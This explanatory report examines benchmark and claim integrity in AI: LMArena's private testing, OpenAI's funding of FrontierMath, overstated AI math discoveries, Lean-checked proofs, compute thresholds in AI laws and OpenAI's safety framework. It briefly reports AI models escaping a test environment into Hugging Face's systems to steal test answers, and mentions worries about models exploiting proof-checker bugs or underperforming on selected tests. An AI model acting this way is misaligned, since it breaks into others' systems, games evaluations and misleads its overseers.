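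LMArena had been announcing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a launch-day score could rest entirely on the votes used to select the best-scoring model. LMArena promised to mark such scores "provisional" until another 2,000 votes had come in, but only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tests exactly ten avoids the label and still gains about 1.5σ from selecting the best one.

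The evidence of favouritism is mixed. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere. Singh and colleagues inferred that only some developers knew about the option, partly because no academic laboratory had used it. But such laboratories also have fewer models to test.

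The Arena also said it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison objected that a developer could still try dozens of models, release one, and quietly drop the rest. In Meta's case, the published score was for a different model from the one people could download.

### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed original problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. A computer can check the answers, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems private. The best models at the time solved less than 2 percent. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent.

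Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would hold back. Epoch was still finalising that set of 50 when it wrote the explanation, so the set could not have been used to check the December announcement.

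The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out the omission and reported that the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch conceded that many of them had not. Epoch was responsible for this, because the contract had allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

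According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, the companies had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement, and this one would still have allowed OpenAI to run several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best, much as Meta could on the Arena. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3.

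### The gap in o3's scores

Epoch's own tests of the released o3 gave a much lower figure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25 percent by September 2025 and that o3 ranked fifth, two places below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 percent, so o3 probably scored about 10 percent or less.

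Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's test, suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness, allowed more computing per problem, or tested o3 on different problems, since it used a set of 180 and Epoch used 290. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, so if Epoch's set included all 180, o3 would have scored about 16 percent even if it had failed the other 110. The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different model from the December preview, as its lower ARC scores had already shown.

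Later models are a better test of whether OpenAI's access mattered, because Epoch can compare their scores on problems OpenAI has solutions to with their scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026.

| Problems | Score where OpenAI holds the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, the original set | 52% | 42% |
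| Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what cheating would produce. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Five of them were among the 20 problems, out of 48, that Epoch had withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If access made no difference, we would expect between three and four.

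These comparisons make it unlikely that leaked solutions account for much of the later progress, but they cannot settle what happened with o3 in December 2024. The protection on Tiers 1–3 is also incomplete, because OpenAI has the text of every problem and could pay mathematicians to solve the rest.

### What Epoch changed, and the 2026 result

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its results pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding. When Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of several cooperating AI agents, it entered the Tier 4 problems itself so that the developers never saw them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems.

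The test also contained many wrong answers and badly worded problems, so a model could lose the point for a correct answer. After OpenAI noticed more errors than it had expected, Epoch used two AI models to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians review them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, records errors in 42 percent of the problems. On Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43.

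In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4, compared with a best score of about 5 percent when the tier was new in July 2025. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch declared the tier saturated about fourteen months after suggesting that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades.

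The 97.6 percent is OpenAI's own figure, on a test that OpenAI paid for. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 90.2 percent, and Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's problems or solutions. Someone who learned about the undisclosed funding in early 2025 had good reason to distrust the 25 percent, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI could not do this kind of mathematics or would not be able to soon, because the funding was not evidence of how fast the models were improving.

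For Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so no sponsor could have had an answer key. Astra solved two of them, and the other four models tested solved none.

### Who pays the evaluators

Both evaluators depend on the developers they test. Arena needs their models to attract visitors, and Epoch had early access to GPT-5.4.

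Arena now also earns fees from the companies it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In October, investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Announcing the investment, Arena said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena's defence as "structural neutrality".

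Arena's paid service did not yet exist in early 2025, so the fees can't explain the private testing at that time. Arena then depended on developers mainly for models, although its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), also acknowledges support from Google and Microsoft. Now that Arena charges fees, it could lose more revenue by offending a large developer.

Epoch relies much more on grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, in October 2026. It also lists work for developers, including the FrontierMath audit for OpenAI and the co-mathematician test for Google DeepMind in 2026, but doesn't give the amounts. Epoch says it also holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success.

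The terms of a payment can matter more than the payment. In 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish whatever it found, and reported a score of 2 percent on Tier 4. Its 2024 contract with OpenAI had required it to get permission even to name OpenAI as its sponsor. Singh and colleagues asked for a similar guarantee of publication on the Arena, with a permanent public score for every private test. LMArena's published plans included clearer labels and a list of retired models, but did not include this guarantee.

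## Claims of AI discovery: from the Erdős episode of 2025 to machine-checked proofs

A test made of open problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős, works only if someone has confirmed that the problems are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but other people had already solved all of them.

### Ten problems from a website

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI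 researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot, he explained that listing a problem as open on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

The error was treating problems "listed as open" as "previously unsolved". Weil may have made it honestly, since "found solutions" can describe a literature search as well as a discovery. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That is harsher than Bloom's account, in which GPT-5 found references. Finding ten papers that a specialist had missed is useful, and OpenAI could have advertised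 that instead.

Unlike "Welcome to the AGI era", Weil's claim was about specific problems, and it was discredited within days because the person who knew most about the status of those problems read it.

In 2026, within a year of Weil's mistake, an internal OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem dating from 1946, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The episode was also a poor guide, then, to whether AI could do more than look up old proofs.

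### Two gold medals and two sets of graders

Three months before Weil's post, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. Each company's system solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42.

The contest's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its answers, and announced its result two days before Google DeepMind did. The choice of graders mattered because a gold medal required 35 points that year, and losing one point for a gap in an argument would have turned gold into silver.

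A panel that the company picks has less reason to be strict than the organisers do, even if its members are honest. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the proofs, so any competent mathematician could check them for gaps. But reading a proof closely takes hours, and most people who saw the headline would not do it.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Ordinary proofs skip steps that the reader can fill in. In Lean, the author must supply every step or use software to fill it in, and a small program called the kernel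 rejects the proof if any step fails.

In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees said they were 99 percent certain that the proof was right but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, which took until 2014.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one somebody announced. Suppose a company says it has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean file has "two odd numbers" instead of "two primes". That version is trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the company's announcement would still be false.

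Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example of how easily a formal statement can go wrong. It presents two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. An expert would spot this at once, but other statements are much harder to read. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions just to state the conjecture.

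In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, according to the same post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who took "with Lean code" to mean "checked" would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of the papers with code. The papers without code carry more risk, and a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of them.

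### How mathematicians certified the Riemann proof

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers stay about as close to their expected frequency as possible. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts review.

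The table shows what could have gone wrong and how the volunteers ruled it out.

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
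| The checking software has a bug | Several checkers, by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof |

Only the first check needed human judgment, and the dates make it unusually convincing. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement 16 months before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Anthropic could not have worded the theorem to suit what Claude could prove.

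The last check had become more important during 2026. AI models had grown good at finding bugs in software, including the Lean kernel, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked. But he built a checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The guarantee assumes standard set theory, as most of mathematics does.

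A dishonest author could also slip in an assumption, for example by declaring the hard part of the argument an axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for this. He compiled all 175,187 files on his university's computers and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran a second, independently written kernel over the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems use, and it reported no errors.

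These checks are strong because they don't depend on trusting Anthropic or on anyone understanding the proof. Nobody fully understood it when the communities certified it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses, which are proved in the Lean code but not in the guide. A mathematician who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true still has a lot to read, though a shortened proof of about 76,000 lines, posted five days after the first, should help.

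Checking a proof this large also takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the autumn, the Xena blogger tried to compile the 13 million lines at home and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. A check that depends on the company's own hardware is a little less independent, although anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it.

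The proof is a meaningful milestone partly because people had chosen the problem long before. With earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI solved were just those that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that people had named the problem for three decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that a week before the proof, forecasters had still expected one in 2035.

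### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

The Riemann proof followed a bitter argument about the Navier–Stokes problem. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, with the speed becoming infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the answer since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, proves that such a flow can break down, and includes a formal proof in Lean. The proof uses a smooth outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows, although Scientific American describes this as an often-ignored part of the problem.

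Quanta Magazine reports that twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had announced similar results for several related equations. His collaborator was Alpöge, working in a private capacity. Willison (2026) summarizes their account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The pair had worked on the subject for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made their breakthrough on August 15. They had a Lean-verified proof a week later, but the models' explanation was barely readable, and they wanted to turn it into proper mathematics before publishing.

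Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of this work and then focused on outside forces, an approach he says almost nobody else was trying. He also asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. He did not claim to know that OpenAI had trained on them.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says it set its model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had played some part, but considered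 this unlikely. It also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the model was not influenced by his prompts from the period of the breakthrough, but it might have been influenced by those from the months of work before it.

Both sides agree that the rumour came before OpenAI's effort. Even a vague rumour was useful, because a company is more willing to spend heavily on a problem once it thinks somebody has solved it. The similarity between the two approaches is harder to explain, but there is a good innocent explanation. According to Quanta, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed, and a model could have found it in the literature. Buckmaster doubts that a model given only the problem would have chosen that strategy within days. OpenAI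 holds most of the records that could settle this, and says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

*No. 025* (Torres, 2026) cites the mathematician Olga Holtz, who pointed out that verification cannot by itself settle credit or show that the discovery process was fair. A Lean proof would not have caught Weil's mistake in 2025 either, since a correct proof can be decades old.

Commercial rivalry made the argument over credit worse. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority. Buckmaster says the company offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result but did not want Alpöge as an author, because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. The race also led the two to release papers that Buckmaster considered badly written, because they felt they could not wait. In November, they proved that the flow can break down with no outside force, a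 stronger result than OpenAI's.

### The human share and the bill

"AI solved it" can describe a model that receives a problem and returns a proof, or a team of experts that uses a model for months. A company without such experts could replicate only the first. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told him and Alpöge that its model had needed very little human input, but that it emerged during a call that a whole team had worked on the project, starting the model on easier problems. The resulting paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a note by a Belgian researcher, objects that readers therefore cannot tell what the staff contributed and what the agents did.

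Alpöge was more forthcoming about the Riemann proof. He wrote that he had proposed combining two ideas from a simpler setting and had guided Claude to the right version of the problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He had so little mastery of some of the mathematics that he released only the Lean code. His account is fairly credible because he gave Claude credit that he could have kept for himself. But it also makes his employer's product look good, and he pieced together part of the history from a timeline that Claude wrote.

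In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, that current AI could not have found it alone, and that it therefore does not show that AGI has arrived. The first point agrees with Alpöge's account. The second goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has reported a test in which Claude tried the problem without Alpöge and failed. The evidence does support the claim that a very good mathematician and a model together did in weeks or months what mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years.

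Headlines also tend to leave out the cost. According to many of them, OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. About 10,000 agents were working, which amounts to roughly 100 years of agent time if all of them ran throughout. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to check the proof in Lean. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, puts the cost in the millions of dollars, more than the prize. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize and that its goal was to report on the progress of its models. The spending makes sense as research and advertising, but at that cost, a customer with a monthly subscription should not expect the same performance.

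OpenAI's agents tried all six Millennium problems that were still open in September, along with a few other important problems, and the company announced a full solution to one, Navier–Stokes. That gives a rough sense of the success rate. A reader who saw only the announcement might have thought the model could solve any problem OpenAI gave it.

Financial motives can also affect when a company announces a result. Marcus noted that the Riemann proof appeared just after the stock market had closed for the week. Alpöge wrote that he had asked Anthropic's leadership when he could announce it and that there was "a constraint to respect", which he did not specify. He added that a cynical reading of the timing would be false. Outsiders can't determine whether financial motives affected the timing, but they didn't need to know that to check the proof.

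### A discovery with no proof checker

Biology has nothing like Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR systems to recognise and cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and scientists have adapted some of these systems to edit genes.

Other biologists can confirm fairly quickly that the DNA sequences exist and resemble known ones. Finding out what the enzymes do takes much longer, because someone has to make them, put them into living cells, expose the cells to viruses or other DNA, and compare the results with cells that lack the enzymes. A negative result may only mean that the experimenters tried the wrong virus. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*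 (2026).

The priority dispute resembled the one over Navier–Stokes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought a likelier explanation was that people had steered the search more than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

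Mathematicians could argue about credit for the Navier–Stokes result while agreeing that OpenAI had a proof. With the enzymes, the value of the discovery was uncertain as well. They could be worth a great deal if they cut DNA precisely at a chosen place, but they might instead do something that bacteria need and nobody else can use. Only laboratory work can establish which is true.

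## Understating capability to avoid regulatory thresholds

When a law imposes obligations or a sales ban on products that reach a certain level of performance, a company may prefer its product to measure slightly below that level. The best-documented case is Nvidia, which since 2022 has openly and legally designed several AI chips for China to stay under American export limits. It is much harder to establish whether AI developers have understated what their models can do.

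### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022, the US government began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would refuse most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first was a link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. The second was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.

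Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. A month after the rule appeared, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering a version for China called the A800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The company had a clear commercial motive, as it had said the restrictions could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the A800, which gives a score of 4,992. This score is over the limit, so the A800 fell outside the rule only because its link speed was 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then reduced the link speed of its newer H100 as well to make the H800.

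| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 limits | Licence needed for China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says that the chip's links were slower "for regulatory compliance". To compensate, the engineers equipped each group of eight chips with eight fast network cards, avoided a training method that needs constant traffic between chips, and arranged the work so that the chips could calculate while they exchanged data. The slower links required extra engineering work but did not prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model.

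American officials came to a similar view. They believed that chips like these could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET reports. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the rule and added performance density, which is the processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence, in some cases through a faster procedure, if it met any of these conditions:

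- performance of at least 4,800
- performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Multiplying 148 by 16 bits gives a performance score of 2,368, and dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 2.9. The chip would have needed a licence if it were 1.5 percent faster.

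Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" and found that one of the new chips, the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory for each word it generates, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. The rule did not limit memory speed and no longer limited link speed, so the H20 could have fast memory and the full link speed.

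Nvidia published the specifications, and the chips really were slower in the respects that the rule measured, so this was not suppression. CSET describes them as "legally developed". Officials cared about how useful a chip was for AI, but had to write a rule about things they could measure. This is another case of Goodhart's law. Twice in about a year, Nvidia made chips that complied with the rule but were still useful for AI.

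President Trump later relaxed the limits that the H20 was designed to meet. He approved sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Which developers the AI laws cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

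A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, and can contest the presumption that the model carries systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore does not take on the duties automatically, but the Commission could still impose them.

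California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect the same day, adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

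Like the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a revenue limit is easy to audit but weak evidence of what a model can do. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a developer from avoiding the limit by splitting into smaller companies. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue could train the most powerful model in the world and still avoid most of the duties California imposes.

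### How to count training computation

For an ordinary language model, researchers estimate training computation as

6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. This takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 4 percent below the European threshold. Developers usually train a model further after this main run, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers. They may also have used another model to generate some of the training text. If that model has 400 billion parameters and generated one trillion tokens, it needed about 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹², or 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula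 uses 2 instead of 6 here because the model was generating text rather than being trained.

| What the developer counts | Total (10²⁴ FLOP) | European line of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run only | 9.6 | Below |
| Main run and later training worth 10 percent of it | 10.6 | Above |
| Main run and the writing of training text | 10.4 | Above |
| All three | 11.4 | Above |

The laws settle some of these choices. The AI Act's introductory text counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data toward the total, so the bottom row is the right one in Europe. California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. Two honest developers with identical models could therefore report different totals to different governments.

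A developer can also estimate the total number of operations from its hardware. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 28 days at 40 percent of capacity, they perform about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 42 percent, the total is just above 10²⁵. An engineer who rounds 42 percent down to 40 therefore puts the model below the legal threshold of 10²⁵, and may do this without thinking about the law.

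A model's parameter count can also mislead people. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Because idle parameters perform no operations, the correct estimate of training compute counts only those in use. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

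Distillation creates a larger gap, because it lets a developer train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, two trillion of which come from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the teacher's text takes 1.6 × 10²⁴, so the total is 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold. That total excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which might have been almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the student gains some of the resulting capability. New York's legislators addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

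All of these totals exclude the computation used to run the finished model. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored higher on the first ARC test when it made more tries at each puzzle, with no extra training. As developers get more ability from longer reasoning and better harnesses, the amount of training computation becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

A law could use test scores instead, but developers can make a model underperform on selected tests while it keeps its abilities elsewhere.

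### "Not a frontier model"

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, stated that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* reports that OpenAI published a version without that line hours after the release, and that the company had used more computing power for GPT-4.5 than for any earlier release. On OpenAI's website, the *GPT-4.5 system card* introduced the model as "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet".

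OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5 as "not frontier" was fair if the reasons it gave are right. The wording still looks suspicious when applied to a company's largest model, since lawmakers and voluntary agreements use "frontier" for models that need extra care. In the original passage, which The Verge quoted, OpenAI said the model introduced no new frontier capabilities compared with its earlier reasoning models, and did worse than o1, o3-mini and the company's deep research tool on most tests of dangerous abilities. If so, GPT-4.5 is a good example of how a model can be larger without being more capable.

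The dates are also evidence against a legal motive. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Even then, calling a model "not frontier" would have made no difference, because both laws base their thresholds on computation. OpenAI more likely included the sentence to lower expectations. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* noted how odd it was that somebody at the company had felt the need to include it. Deleting it made the model sound stronger, whereas a company trying to avoid regulation would want it to sound weaker.

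### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

A year later, OpenAI faced a more serious accusation. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels and requires extra safeguards at the "High" and "Critical" levels. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

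The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that under OpenAI's framework the label required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving inside the company, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. This would have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

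OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

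OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was fairly weak. In its system card, the company wrote that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a test of work at a computer's command line. It also reported that US government testers saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. That result should have made OpenAI less sure, even though progress on one kind of task, with experts setting the work, does not prove that a model could pursue its own plan inside a company.

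The documents show that OpenAI had the opportunity to avoid its own threshold. It wrote the threshold, chose the tests, judged the results, and then explained what the threshold had meant in the same document that covered the model depending on that explanation. The documents contain no evidence of motive, such as a message proposing to read the rule narrowly to save time. The internal remarks about "contingent payment" in the Auris case were evidence of motive. An honest team that had drafted its policy badly would have left much the same public record as a team trying to avoid the threshold. The same is true of the unpublished Five Levels paper.

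### The Hugging Face break-in

The question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several experts thought this met the framework's definition of Critical. The framework said OpenAI would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

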